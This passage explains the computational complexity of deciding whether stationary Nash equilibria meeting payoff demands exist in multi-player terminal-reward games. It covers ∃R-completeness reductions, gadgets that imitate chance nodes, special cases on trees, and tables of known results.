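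**From a solution to an equilibrium.** Now suppose that x is a point of the simplex where every polynomial is 0. Let Player 1 use the probability xᵢ at vᵢ and copy it correctly in every multiplication game, and let nobody ever leave. Player 1 gets 1/2, which is the most that any profile can give them. Players 2 to 5 would get exactly the same by leaving as by staying, because Player 1 uses the same probabilities in both places. Players 6 and 7 each get 1/(2n²) in every evaluation game, which is also what they would get by leaving. Nobody can gain by deviating, and the payoffs are

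(1/2, 1/n, 1 − 1/n, (n + 1)/(2n²), (n² − 1)/(2n²), 1/(4n²), 1/(4n²)),

which meet the demands.

The same comparisons hold from every node, including those the token never reaches, so this profile is also subgame-perfect. The theorem therefore holds for stationary subgame-perfect equilibria as well.

### Where the proof needs stationary strategies

The token can reach vᵢ directly from chance, or because one of Players 2 to 5 left a multiplication game. A stationary strategy must use the same probability xᵢ in all these cases, so leaving is worth exactly xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ, and the copies of xᵢ in different multiplication games must be equal.

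If Player 1 could remember how the token got to vᵢ, the threats would not work. Player 1 could respond to Player 2 leaving by rewarding Players 3 and 5, and to Player 3 leaving by rewarding Players 2 and 4, so whoever left would get nothing. Player 1 would lose nothing by punishing them this way, since Player 1's reward at vᵢ is always 0.

For example, the polynomial x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 is positive everywhere on the simplex, so it has no zero there and no stationary equilibrium meets the demands (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0). With memory, Player 1 can use the probability 1/2 at v₁ and v₂ when the token comes from chance, and punish anyone who leaves. In every multiplication game, Player 1 then continues with probability 1/2 at the first choice and always rewards Player 4 at the second, which also rewards Players 6 and 7.

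Player 6 then gets

(1/4) · (1/2) · (3/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/4) = 5/16

in the evaluation game, and Player 7 gets 3/16. Both are more than the 1/8 they could get by leaving. Player 5 gets nothing by staying but would also get nothing by leaving. Players 1, 2 and 3 each get 1/2 overall, so the profile meets the demands, even though the equation has no solution.

Giving Player 1 a separate copy of vᵢ for each route would have the same effect as memory. The proof depends on several routes leading to one node where the player can't distinguish between them.

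### An equilibrium with irrational probabilities

For q(x) = x₁²/2 − x₂², the coefficients are a₁₁ = 1/2, a₂₂ = −1 and a₁₂ = a₂₁ = 0, and the demands are again (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0, 0). With n = 2, Players 6 and 7 can each leave the evaluation game for 1/8. At the solution x₁ = 2 − √2, x₂ = √2 − 1, the four multiplication games give them these payoffs:

| Pair (i, j) | α | xᵢxⱼ | Player 6 gets | Player 7 gets |
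|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3/4 | 6 − 4√2 ≈ 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.086 |
| (1, 2) | 1/2 | 3√2 − 4 ≈ 0.243 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| (2, 1) | 1/2 | 3√2 − 4 ≈ 0.243 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| (2, 2) | 0 | 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.172 | 0 | 0.172 |

Each player's four payoffs add up to exactly 1/2 before rounding. Chance picks each payoff pair with probability 1/4, so each player has an expected payoff of 1/8 and is willing to stay.

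This is the only solution in the simplex, so in every stationary equilibrium that meets the demands, Player 1 chooses the first terminal at v₁ with the irrational probability 2 − √2. In the four-player game that Ummels and Wojtczak used for SQRTSUM, Player 3's best payoff could also require an irrational probability, but that game has a cycle, whereas this one always ends after a few moves.

Rounded values of x don't give an equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium no player can gain anything by deviating. With x₁ = 0.586 and x₂ = 0.414, q(x) is about 0.0003, so Player 7 gets slightly less than 1/8 and would gain about 0.00004 by leaving.

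Even rational solutions can be too long to write out as ordinary fractions, because repeated squaring (u₁ = 1/2, u₂ = u₁² and so on) can force Player 1 to use a probability whose denominator grows doubly exponentially with the number of squarings.

Now suppose that Player 1 tries x = (1/2, 1/2). The unknowns add up to 1, so Players 2 and 3 get the payoffs they demand, but q(x) = 1/8 − 1/4 = −1/8. By staying in the evaluation game, Player 6 gets

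(1 − 1/8)/8 = 7/64,

and Player 7 gets 9/64. Player 6 can leave for 8/64 and does so. Player 1 then gets nothing from the evaluation game and so nothing at all.

Player 1 could try to keep Player 6 in the game by using the probabilities 2 − √2 and √2 − 1 in the multiplication games while leaving the probabilities at v₁ and v₂ equal to 1/2. This would satisfy Players 6 and 7. But in the games where the first factor is x₁, Player 3 would get only 0.414 by staying and 1/2 by leaving to v₁, so Player 3 would leave. In the games where the first factor is x₂, Player 2 would leave to v₂ for the same reason.

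Making the unknowns larger can also satisfy Players 6 and 7. If x = (0.6, 0.5), then s = 1.1 and q(x) = −0.07, so s² + q(x) = 1.14 and s² − q(x) = 1.28. Both values are above 1, so both players stay. If Player 1 also copies the probabilities correctly, the result is a stationary equilibrium. It fails only the payoff demands, because Player 3 gets 0.45 and demands 0.5.

### Finding some equilibrium of the same game is easy

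Such a game can encode arbitrary polynomial equations, which is surprising because it has no cycles and backward induction finds an equilibrium after visiting each node once. In the 28-node example, Player 1 gets 0 from both terminals at v₁ and v₂, so any choice is optimal. Suppose that backward induction always settles ties in favour of Players 2 and 4, and that players who are indifferent between staying and leaving stay. Then Player 1 always continues in the multiplication games and always rewards Player 4. Nobody leaves, and Players 1, 2 and 3 get 1/2, 1 and 0. This is a positional subgame-perfect equilibrium, but it does not meet Player 3's demand of 1/2.

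The procedure can settle these ties in infinitely many other ways. Every choice of x₁, …, xₙ between 0 and 1 belongs to some stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium. In that equilibrium, Player 1 copies the probabilities correctly, Players 2 to 5 stay, and Players 6 and 7 leave or stay according to what pays them more. Player 1 can't gain by changing strategy, because if Player 6 leaves an evaluation game, Player 1 gets 0 from it whatever they do, and if nobody leaves, Player 1 already gets 1.

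For x = (1/2, 1/2), there is an equilibrium in which Player 6 leaves at once. So an equilibrium always exists. The demands restrict the search to equilibria in which the unknowns add up to 1 and every polynomial is 0, so finding one means solving the equations. Backward induction can't do this, because it fixes the choice at vᵢ before determining how that choice affects Players 6 and 7.

### The same question for one-shot games

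Researchers had already found ∃R-complete problems about equilibria in one-shot games, where every player chooses an action once and all choose simultaneously. Nash's theorem guarantees that every such game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, but the equilibrium may fail to meet given payoff demands. Hansen and Sølvsten set out what was known about both questions:

| Game | Finding some equilibrium | Deciding whether one meets the demands |
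|---|---|---|
| One-shot, 2 players | PPAD-complete | NP-complete |
| One-shot, 3 or more players | FIXP-complete | ∃R-complete |
| Acyclic, stationary strategies, 7 or more players | polynomial time | ∃R-complete |

PPAD and FIXP are classes of search problems that always have a solution, and the difficulty is finding it. Finding any equilibrium is hard in one-shot games. It is easy in acyclic games, but requiring the equilibrium to meet payoff demands makes the problem as hard as it is for three-player one-shot games.

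Decision problems about Nash equilibria in one-shot games move from NP to ∃R when a third player is added. Bilò and Mavronicolas explain in *A Catalog of ∃R-Complete Decision Problems About Nash Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (2016) that a two-player game with rational rewards has equilibria with rational probabilities, so a certificate only has to name the actions each player uses and can be checked in polynomial time. With three players, one player's expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities, and all the equilibria of a game may be irrational.

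Schaefer and Štefankovič first proved that, for three players, it is ∃R-complete to decide whether some equilibrium gives no action a probability above a given number. Jugal Garg and colleagues then proved the same for deciding whether some equilibrium meets given payoff demands. Bilò and Mavronicolas used a single reduction to extend the result to nearly all the questions known to be NP-complete for two players, such as whether some equilibrium gives the players at least a given total payoff.

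*On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) gives a much more direct proof, which works even if the three players' rewards always add up to 0. Player 2 chooses an index i with probability xᵢ, and Player 3 chooses j with probability yⱼ. Player 1 chooses one of the polynomials and a sign. If the coefficient of xᵢyⱼ in that polynomial is a, Player 1 gets 2a and the other two get −a each, with all three rewards negated if the sign is minus.

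The equation from the worked example becomes a pair of polynomials:

x₁y₁ − 2x₂y₂ and x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

The second one is 0 only if x = y, and the first is then 0 only if x₁ = 2 − √2. The coefficients are:

| Player 2's index | Player 3's index | First polynomial | Second polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose every player demands at least 0. Since the rewards always add up to 0, everyone must get exactly 0. If either polynomial were nonzero, Player 1 could gain by choosing it with the right sign, so both must be 0 in any equilibrium that meets the demands. Conversely, if x and y solve the equations, Player 1 can choose among the four combinations of polynomial and sign with equal probability. The signs cancel, so Players 2 and 3 get 0 whatever they do, and Player 1 gets 0 from every action.

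Players 2 and 3 choose independently, without seeing each other's choice, so they pick i and j with probability xᵢyⱼ, and the game needs no multiplication gadget. When players take turns and everyone sees the token, no choice is hidden, so Hansen and Sølvsten must build each product from two successive choices by Player 1 and use four other players to check that both choices have the right probabilities. Theirs was the first ∃R-completeness result for games in which players can see every earlier move.

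## Does the problem stay hard without chance, or when any equilibrium will do?

The seven-player game uses chance nodes to combine its parts, and payoff demands to exclude equilibria that don't correspond to solutions of the equations. Hansen and Sølvsten show that the problem remains ∃R-complete when the chance nodes, the demands, or both are removed. Players can imitate chance, and an option to leave the game can replace a demand.

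### How players imitate a chance node

In a deterministic game, a player called the imitator can choose where the token goes in place of chance, but the game must also enforce the right probabilities. Ummels and Wojtczak do this with two other players, A and B, who can threaten to leave. Hansen and Sølvsten use a modified version of this gadget.

Suppose that a chance node sends the token to exits u₁, …, uₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and ends the game with the remaining probability, which must be positive. The gadget has one stage for each exit, and the token passes through the stages from n down to 1. Stage i works as follows:

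1. A can leave, which ends the game and pays A 1 − q̂ᵢ.
2. If A stays, B can leave for q̂ᵢ.
3. If both stay, the imitator either sends the token to uᵢ or continues to the next stage. Continuing at stage 1 ends the game.

The imitator should continue at stage i with probability

qᵢ = (1 − pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁ − … − pₙ) / (1 − pᵢ₊₁ − … − pₙ).

The denominator is the probability that a real chance node would pick none of the exits uᵢ₊₁, …, uₙ, and the numerator is the probability that it would also not pick uᵢ. The payoffs for leaving use the product q̂ᵢ = q₁ · q₂ · … · qᵢ, which is the probability of continuing from stage i to the end.

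If the token takes any exit, A gets 1 and B gets 0, whatever happens afterwards. If the imitator continues to the end, B gets 1 and A gets 0. The imitator gets 1 in both cases and 0 if A or B leaves. B's expected payoff from stage i is therefore the probability that the imitator continues to the end, and A's is 1 minus that probability. Both stay only if this probability is exactly q̂ᵢ. This condition fixes the imitator's probability at q₁ in stage 1, then at q₂ in stage 2, and so on.

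For example, if a chance node leads to u₁ and u₂ with probability 1/4 each and ends the game with probability 1/2, then q₂ = (1 − 1/4)/1 = 3/4 and q₁ = (1 − 1/2)/(1 − 1/4) = 2/3, so q̂₂ = 1/2 and q̂₁ = 2/3.

| Stage | A can leave for | B can leave for | Imitator takes the exit with probability | Imitator continues with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

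The token takes u₂ with probability 1/4 and u₁ with probability 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/4, and the game ends with probability 1/2, as required.

Suppose the imitator takes u₂ half the time instead. The game ends with probability 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/3, so B leaves at stage 2 to get 1/2. The imitator could make up for this by always continuing at stage 1, which brings the probability of ending back to 1/2 and satisfies both players at stage 2. But A would then get nothing from stage 1 onwards and would leave there to get 1/3. This is why every stage needs its own threats.

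The example also shows why the chance node must end the game with positive probability. If it never did, the imitator would always take the exit at stage 1. A would get 1 and B would get 0 whatever the imitator did at the other stages, so neither could enforce the right probabilities there.

If all n exits and the end are equally likely, the formula gives qᵢ = i/(i + 1). Ummels and Wojtczak used these probabilities to choose among n games in their proof that the problem is SQRTSUM-hard for eight-player games without chance.

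### Thirteen players and no chance nodes

The main game has chance nodes at the start and in each polynomial evaluation game. Hansen and Sølvsten first adjust them so that each has a positive probability of ending the game:

- They merge the opening nodes into one, which leads to each vᵢ with probability 1/(4n) and to each of the ℓ evaluation games with probability 1/(4ℓ). With probability 1/2 it ends the game, and the seven original players get 0.
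- The chance node in each evaluation game leads to each multiplication game with probability 1/(2n²) and ends the game with probability 1/2. This halves what Players 6 and 7 expect from staying, so the payoff for leaving also falls by half, to 1/(4n²).

Players 8, 9 and 10 imitate the opening node, with Player 8 as the imitator. Players 11, 12 and 13 imitate the chance nodes in all the evaluation games, with Player 11 as the imitator. One group of three is enough for all the evaluation games because the token enters at most one of them in any play. This makes thirteen players in total.

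The demands are 1/8 for Player 1, 3/(8n) for Player 2, 3(n − 1)/(8n) for Player 3, 1 for Player 8, 1/4 for Player 11 and 0 for everyone else. Player 8 can get 1 only if nobody leaves the opening gadget. Player 11 can earn a reward only in the evaluation games, which the token enters with probability 1/4, so Player 11 can get 1/4 only if nobody leaves those games either. The gadgets therefore produce the right probabilities, and the rest of the proof works as before. For the polynomial x₁²/2 − x₂², the players own 49 nodes in the new game instead of 28.

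All rewards in this game are non-negative, unlike in Ummels and Wojtczak's version of the gadget. Their games have cycles, and endless play gives a reward of 0, so an imitator who is supposed to prefer endless play to somebody leaving needs a negative reward when somebody leaves. In an acyclic game every play ends, so adding a constant to all of a player's rewards raises that player's payoff by that constant under every strategy profile. This changes no comparison between strategies, so rewards of 1 for an ordinary ending and 0 for a departure work just as well as 0 and −1. With cycles, the same shift would make endless play less attractive relative to the terminals.

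### One player who must win

In verification, the question is often whether one particular player can win with certainty. The main reduction instead makes fractional demands for three players. Hansen and Sølvsten replace these demands with options to leave. Before the main game begins, Players 1, 2 and 3 can each end the game with rewards

(1/2, 1/n, 1 − 1/n, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The last reward is for a new Player 8, who never moves. The numbering restarts from the seven-player game with chance nodes. Player 8 gets 1 at every terminal of the main game and 0 if anyone leaves beforehand.

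Player 8 therefore wins with probability 1 exactly when nobody leaves. Player 1 stays only if their expected payoff in the main game is at least 1/2, Player 2 only if theirs is at least 1/n, and Player 3 only if theirs is at least 1 − 1/n. These are the original payoff demands, so a stationary equilibrium in which Player 8 wins with probability 1 exists exactly when the equations have a solution.

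Chance nodes can then replace the fractional rewards with rewards of 0 and 1, so the problem is ∃R-complete even for acyclic eight-player games in which players only win or lose.

### Any equilibrium at all

Every acyclic game has a stationary equilibrium, so existence is only in question for games with cycles. For these, Hansen and Sølvsten attach a game with no stationary equilibrium, so that the token reaches it if any demand goes unmet.

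Players 1, 2 and 3 can again leave before the main game begins, but now they leave to a chance node. With probability 1/2, it leads to a terminal that pays them 1, 2/n and 2 − 2/n, which are twice their demands. Otherwise it leads to the three-player cycle game, which is played by Players 4, 5 and 6 and pays Players 1, 2 and 3 nothing. Leaving therefore gives each of Players 1, 2 and 3 an expected payoff equal to their demand.

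If somebody leaves with positive probability, the token sometimes reaches the cycle game, where at least one of Players 4, 5 and 6 can always gain by changing strategy. The nodes of the cycle game appear nowhere else, so this change doesn't affect play in the main game, and the profile is not an equilibrium. If nobody leaves, the token never reaches the cycle game, so the strategies there don't affect the payoffs. The combined game therefore has a stationary equilibrium exactly when the main game has one that meets the demands.

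The combined game has a stationary equilibrium for x₁²/2 − x₂², which has a zero in the simplex, but not for x₁²/2 + x₂²/2, which has no zero there. The game still has seven players, all rewards are non-negative, and the only cycle has three nodes.

The chance node before the cycle game is needed because the cycle game can't guarantee anyone a positive payoff. If its players pass the token forever, everyone gets 0.

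### Any equilibrium, without chance

Without that chance node, leaving leads straight to the attached game and gives a payoff of 0. Hansen and Sølvsten therefore lower the rewards in the thirteen-player main game. They subtract 1/8 from every terminal reward of Player 1, 3/(8n) from those of Player 2, 3(n − 1)/(8n) from those of Player 3, 1 from those of Player 8 and 1/4 from those of Player 11. The main game is acyclic, so each player's payoff falls by exactly the amount subtracted. Any of these five players whose payoff met the demand before the subtraction now gets at least 0, the payoff from leaving.

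Players 4, 5 and 6 play the attached game, which is the deterministic seven-node game of Boros and colleagues. Deciding whether a thirteen-player deterministic terminal-reward game has any stationary equilibrium is therefore ∃R-complete.

This proof uses negative rewards in both parts, and it is not clear that any proof could avoid them. If every deterministic game with non-negative rewards has a stationary equilibrium, then deciding whether such a game has one is trivial. *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games* (Boros, Gurvich and Makino, 2025) proves that a positional equilibrium exists if every player ranks endless play last and the game has at most three terminals.

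Their proof considers a smallest counterexample. They show that no player in it can move directly to their favourite or least favourite terminal, since otherwise deleting some arrows would give a smaller counterexample. Every direct move to a terminal must therefore lead to the moving player's second choice. A player who already gets their second choice could gain only by reaching their favourite, and they can't reach it unless another player moves there. This argument no longer works with four terminals, because there are then two middle ranks.

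They conjecture that the theorem holds for any number of terminals. In 2016, Boros and colleagues had conjectured that some larger game would be a counterexample.

### Reaching a set or staying in one

In a reach-a-set game, every player has a reachability objective. The seven-player game with the attached cycle game becomes a reach-a-set game if we scale its rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and use chance nodes to turn them into wins and losses. Each player's targets are then the terminals where they win. Deciding whether a reach-a-set game has a stationary equilibrium is therefore ∃R-complete for seven players. Michael Ummels had earlier shown that this question is NP-hard and SQRTSUM-hard.

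The problem is in ∃R even if the targets are not terminals. The polynomial system can express each player's payoff as if the game ended at that player's targets, because later play cannot change whether that player has won.

In a stay-in-a-set game, endless play can be the best outcome instead of the worst. The three-player cycle game no longer works as the attachment, so Hansen and Sølvsten have Players 4 and 5 play the two-player game of Hansen and Raskin instead.

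The reduction halves every reward in the rest of the game and subtracts 1, so all rewards lie between −1 and 0. Chance nodes can then turn them into losses, worth −1, and wins, worth 0. Every node of the attached game is unsafe for Players 1, 2 and 3, so they lose as soon as the token enters it. A loss is worth −1, which is what a reward of 0 becomes after this rescaling, so leaving is still worth exactly the rescaled demand. This proves ∃R-completeness for seven players here too.

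### Average rewards

In an average-reward game, also called a mean-payoff game, every node gives each player a reward, and a player's payoff is the long-run average. A terminal-reward game is a special case in which nonterminal nodes give 0 and the token stays at a terminal forever once it arrives. The results about whether any stationary equilibrium exists therefore carry over to average-reward games. There they no longer need negative rewards, because adding the same number to a player's reward at every node raises all of that player's payoffs by that number, including the payoff from endless play.

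Hansen and Sølvsten show that the problem with payoff demands remains ∃R-complete if every reward is 0 or 1, for seven players with chance nodes and thirteen without. They use a device from Ummels and Wojtczak, which replaces a terminal that has fractional rewards with a cycle of nodes. In the game for x₁²/2 − x₂², one terminal gives Player 6 a reward of 3/4 and Player 7 a reward of 1/4. A cycle of four nodes has the same effect if three of them give a reward of 1 to Player 6 and the fourth gives a reward of 1 to Player 7. The moves before the token enters the cycle don't affect the long-run average reward. A fraction with denominator d takes a cycle of d nodes, so the equations need coefficients with small denominators, which extra unknowns can provide.

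### The results together

The theorems about payoff demands and about a player who is certain to win also hold for stationary subgame-perfect equilibria. The constructions that attach a game without an equilibrium don't work for subgame-perfect equilibria, because the players' strategies would have to form an equilibrium in the attached game too. The combined game therefore never has a stationary subgame-perfect equilibrium, whether or not the equations have a solution.

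| Question about stationary equilibria | Game | Answer | Proved for subgame-perfect equilibria too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one meet the demands? | acyclic, no negative rewards | ∃R-complete, 7 players | yes |
| Does one meet the demands? | acyclic, no negative rewards, no chance | ∃R-complete, 13 players | yes |
| Does one meet the demands? | average rewards, all 0 or 1 | ∃R-complete, 7 players | yes |
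| Does one meet the demands? | average rewards, all 0 or 1, no chance | ∃R-complete, 13 players | yes |
| Is a given player certain to win in one? | acyclic, rewards 0 and 1 | ∃R-complete, 8 players | yes |
| Does any exist? | no negative rewards | ∃R-complete, 7 players | no |
| Does any exist? | some negative rewards, no chance | ∃R-complete, 13 players | no |
| Does any exist? | reach-a-set | ∃R-complete, 7 players | no |
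| Does any exist? | stay-in-a-set | ∃R-complete, 7 players | no |
| Does any exist? | each player wants to reach a set or stay in one, no chance | **always yes** (2026 theorem) | yes |
| Does any exist? | endless play worst for everyone, at most 3 terminals, no chance | **always yes** | no |

### Where an equilibrium always exists

A 2026 theorem by Alluwaym and colleagues makes the existence question trivial for reach-a-set and stay-in-a-set games without chance nodes, even when some players want to reach a set and others want to stay in one. The existence question is therefore hard only when these games have chance nodes.

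The theorem also answers a question Hansen and Raskin left open in 2019, whether every deterministic three-player game with such a mixture of goals has a stationary equilibrium. They thought the seven-node game of Boros and colleagues came close to a counterexample, because its rewards can be non-negative for Player 2 and non-positive for Players 1 and 3. It isn't a counterexample because its rewards aren't limited to winning and losing.

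The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not one that meets given demands. Hansen and Sølvsten's thirteen-player game doesn't settle how hard it is to decide whether such an equilibrium exists in deterministic games where players only win or lose, because the players who make sure the imitators copy correctly can leave the game for fractional payoffs such as 1/3.

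## Which restrictions make the problem easier?

In Hansen and Sølvsten's seven-player game, several routes lead to the same node, and Player 1 can't tell which one was taken. Their method of copying probabilities fails in a tree because only one route leads to each node. Memory also makes no difference there, because the current node determines the whole history.

### Two players on a tree

*An Efficient Optimal-Equilibrium Algorithm for Two-player Game Trees* (Littman, Ravi and colleagues, 2012) sketches a proof that the problem is NP-hard even for two-player trees, if they contain chance nodes. The proof is a reduction from the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items within a weight limit. Hansen and Sølvsten give a variation that reduces from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of positive whole numbers splits into two parts with the same sum.

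Suppose the list is a₁, …, aₙ, with sum K. Chance picks one of the n items with equal probability, and the players then decide who gets it:

1. Player 1 can give the item to Player 2, which ends the game with rewards (0, aᵢ), or pass.
2. If Player 1 passes, Player 2 can give the item to Player 1, with rewards (aᵢ, 0), or throw it away, with rewards (0, 0).

Each player demands K/(2n). Player 2 gets nothing after a pass, so any choice there is optimal. If Player 2 would give the item to Player 1 with probability g > 0, Player 1 passes, and the payoffs from this item are (g · aᵢ, 0). If g = 0, Player 1 gets nothing either way and can give the item to Player 2 with any probability h, so the payoffs are (0, h · aᵢ). Only one player can benefit from each item, and that player gets its full value only if g or h is 1. The two demands add up to K/n, the most that the players can get together, so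 meeting both requires every item to give its full value to one player. An equilibrium therefore meets the demands exactly when it splits the list into two parts with equal sums.

For the list (3, 1, 2), each player demands 1. If Player 1 gets the 3 and Player 2 gets the 1 and the 2, both expect 3/3 = 1. For the list (4, 1, 1), each player again demands 1, but if Player 1 gets the 4 and Player 2 gets the rest, their expected payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3. Player 2 could hand over the 4 only three quarters of the time, but this would reduce Player 1's payoff to 1 without increasing Player 2's.

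The partition problem is easy when the numbers are short whole numbers, because an algorithm can list every sum they can reach. Hansen and Sølvsten cite a 2018 result by Dominik Wojtczak that the problem remains NP-complete for short fractions. The tree problem is therefore hard even if every number in the game is short.

The problem for two-player trees is also in NP, so it is NP-complete. For subgame-perfect equilibria, the certificate need not include probabilities. At a node where Player 1 randomises, all the arrows in use give Player 1 the same payoff. Player 2's payoff can be any value between the lowest and highest that these arrows give Player 2, since some mixture produces each one. The certificate lists the arrows in use at each node and, among them, the worst and the best for the other player. The payoffs then only have to satisfy linear equations and inequalities, which linear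 programming can solve. The argument doesn't require a tree, so it also works for two-player acyclic games.

### Two-player trees without chance

Littman and colleagues solve the two-player problem in polynomial time when there are no chance nodes. In one of their examples, Player 2 can end the game with rewards (1000, 4) or move to a node where Player 1 chooses between (2, 3) and (2, 100). Player 1 is indifferent, so backward induction might break the tie in favour of the higher total, (2, 100). Player 2 would then move to Player 1's node, and backward induction would miss the equilibrium with rewards (1000, 4).

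Their algorithm avoids this by computing every equilibrium payoff at each node, from the bottom up. At Player 1's node, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets anything from 3 to 100. At the initial node, the possible payoffs are:

- (2, y) for any y from 4 to 100, if Player 2 moves to Player 1's node;
- (1000, 4), if Player 2 ends the game;
- (x, 4) for any x from 2 to 1000, if Player 1's choice gives Player 2 exactly 4 and Player 2 randomises.

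These sets always consist of points, line segments and rectangles on a grid defined by the terminal rewards, so they stay small. The running time grows at most with the cube of the number of nodes. Littman and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 random hands of the card game Oh Hell!, played by two players with open cards. With five cards each, plain backward induction missed the highest total payoff in 41.5% of hands. In 11.8%, the players had to randomise to reach it.

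The method fails when there is a chance node because the node averages payoffs, and the averages do not stay on the grid. In the partition game, each of the n items can go to either player, so the set at the initial node can have 2ⁿ different corners.

### More players on a tree

Littman and colleagues left open whether their result extends to three or more players. Hansen and Sølvsten show that it doesn't extend to five players, unless P = NP. Players 3, 4 and 5 imitate the chance node in the partition game, as in the thirteen-player construction.

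In 2020, Hansen and Sølvsten also listed as open whether the problem is in NP for trees with any number of players. Nobody seems to have published an answer since. The certificate for two players doesn't work for three, because the same mixture must give both Player 2 and Player 3 the right payoffs.

A tree with five players, seven nodes and no chance moves can even force equilibrium probabilities to be irrational. Player 1 moves left or right, and then Player 2, who always gets 0, decides whether Player 1 wins. Let l be the probability that Player 1 moves left, and w the probability that Player 1 wins. If Player 1 uses both moves in equilibrium, they must give the same chance of winning, so the probability of moving left and winning is l · w. This also holds if Player 1 uses only one move.

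| Outcome | Probability | Player 3 gets | Player 4 gets | Player 5 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, Player 1 wins | lw | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| left, Player 1 loses | l(1 − w) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right, Player 1 wins | (1 − l)w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| right, Player 1 loses | (1 − l)(1 − w) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose Players 3 and 4 each demand 3/4 and Player 5 demands 1/2. The expected payoffs of Players 3 and 4 are (1 + l − w + lw)/2 and (1 − l + w + lw)/2. They add up to 1 + lw, so lw must be at least 1/2. Player 5 gets 1 − lw, so lw can't exceed 1/2. When lw = 1/2, Players 3 and 4 are both satisfied only if l = w, which gives l = w = 1/√2.

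This suggests that the answer to Hansen and Sølvsten's question is no if the number of players can grow. A chance node could lead to many such games, each multiplying two probabilities, and additional players with suitable demands could compare the results. That appears to be enough to express any system of quadratic equations. If so, the problem is in NP only if NP = ∃R. The argument needs new players for each equation, so it doesn't apply to a fixed number of players.

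### Memory in acyclic games

Trees also help with acyclic games in which players have memory. Making a separate copy of each node for every route that leads there turns the game into a tree. Strategies with memory in the original game become stationary strategies on the tree, so an algorithm can decide the constrained existence problem. This fails for games with cycles because they have infinitely many routes, even if they end with probability 1.

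The tree can be exponentially larger than the graph. A chain of 30 diamonds, in which the token goes left or right around each, has 91 nodes but more than a billion routes. Solving the tree's polynomial system with Canny's algorithm could therefore take exponential space. The ∃R-hardness proof for stationary strategies doesn't carry over, because Player 1 could use memory to punish whoever leaves. Hansen and Sølvsten asked in 2020 for the exact complexity of this problem, and that question also still seems to be open.

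### Positional strategies

A positional profile is a list with one arrow for each player's node, so it is short enough to guess. Ummels and Wojtczak check a guess as follows:

1. Keep only the chosen arrows and compute every player's payoff from the linear equations.
2. For each player, fix the others' choices and compute the best payoff the player could get, by linear programming.
3. Accept if no player's best payoff is higher than their actual payoff and the payoffs meet the constraints.

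The only probabilities in these calculations are the chance probabilities from the input, so all the numbers are fractions of polynomial length and each step takes polynomial time. The problem is therefore in NP.

The problem is also NP-hard for two players using positional strategies, because Ummels and Wojtczak's reduction from logical formulas forces Player 0 to choose without randomising. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński had earlier proved NP-completeness for an unlimited number of players.

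On trees without chance nodes, positional equilibria are easy to find for any number of players. Every positional profile leads to a single terminal, so an algorithm can work upwards and list the terminals that some subgame-perfect equilibrium reaches from each node. A terminal from one child's list stays on the node's list if every other child's list includes a terminal that is no better for the node's owner. Hansen and Sølvsten state that their hardness result for five-player trees also holds for positional subgame-perfect equilibria, but this can't be right unless P = NP. Their proof uses an imitator who has to randomise, which positional strategies don't allow.

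### Winning or losing for certain

The problem is also easier if the demands specify, for every player, whether they win or lose with probability 1. If rewards are 0 or 1, Ummels and Wojtczak's algorithm takes polynomial time, even though it allows strategies with memory:

1. For each player who should lose, find the nodes from which that player could win with positive probability even if all the others cooperated against them. Delete these nodes.
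2. Treat all the players as one and check whether this single player can make sure, with probability 1, that the required players win and the others lose.

The algorithm finds the nodes in step 1 by working backwards from the terminals where the player wins. It adds a node that belongs to the player or to chance if at least one of its arrows leads to a node already found, and any other node if all its arrows lead to nodes already found.

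The deletions are necessary because a player who gets 0 would deviate at any node with a positive chance of winning. They are also sufficient because the players who win can't do better, and if a losing player deviates, the others can cooperate to keep that player's payoff at 0.

Ummels and Wojtczak's acyclic game in which Player 3 needs memory to win illustrates the method. If only Player 3 should win, step 1 deletes only the terminals (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), because Player 3 can always stop Player 1 from winning by choosing (0, 1, 0) and Player 2 by choosing (1, 0, 0). The token can still go from Player 1 to Player 2 and on to (0, 0, 1), so the answer is yes.

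If everybody should win, the algorithm deletes nothing and nobody has to threaten anyone, so a positional equilibrium is enough.

The demands must cover every player, since the problem is undecidable if they require only that Player 0 wins with certainty.

The method also takes polynomial time if each player's goal is to visit some good node infinitely often. For general Muller objectives, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

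Changing how players value outcomes can also make the problem easier. In Brice's thesis, an extreme pessimist values a profile by the worst payoff that has positive probability, and an extreme optimist by the best. If every player is one or the other, the constrained existence problem is NP-complete for unrestricted strategies, and it can be solved in polynomial time if all are optimists. *Finding equilibria* (2025) shows that with a milder attitude to risk, the problem remains undecidable for pure strategies and is NP-hard and SQRTSUM-hard for stationary ones.

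### From two players to seven

Hardness for a given number of players carries over to any larger number, because a game can include players who never move. Membership in ∃R holds for any number. For stationary equilibria with payoff demands or bounds, the following is known:

| Players | Known results |
|---|---|
| 2 | NP-hard, and NP-complete on trees |
| 3 | NP-hard even if the only demand is that one player wins with certainty |
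| 4 | SQRTSUM-hard |
| 5 or 6 | an equilibrium may need doubly exponentially small probabilities |
| 7 or more | ∃R-complete |

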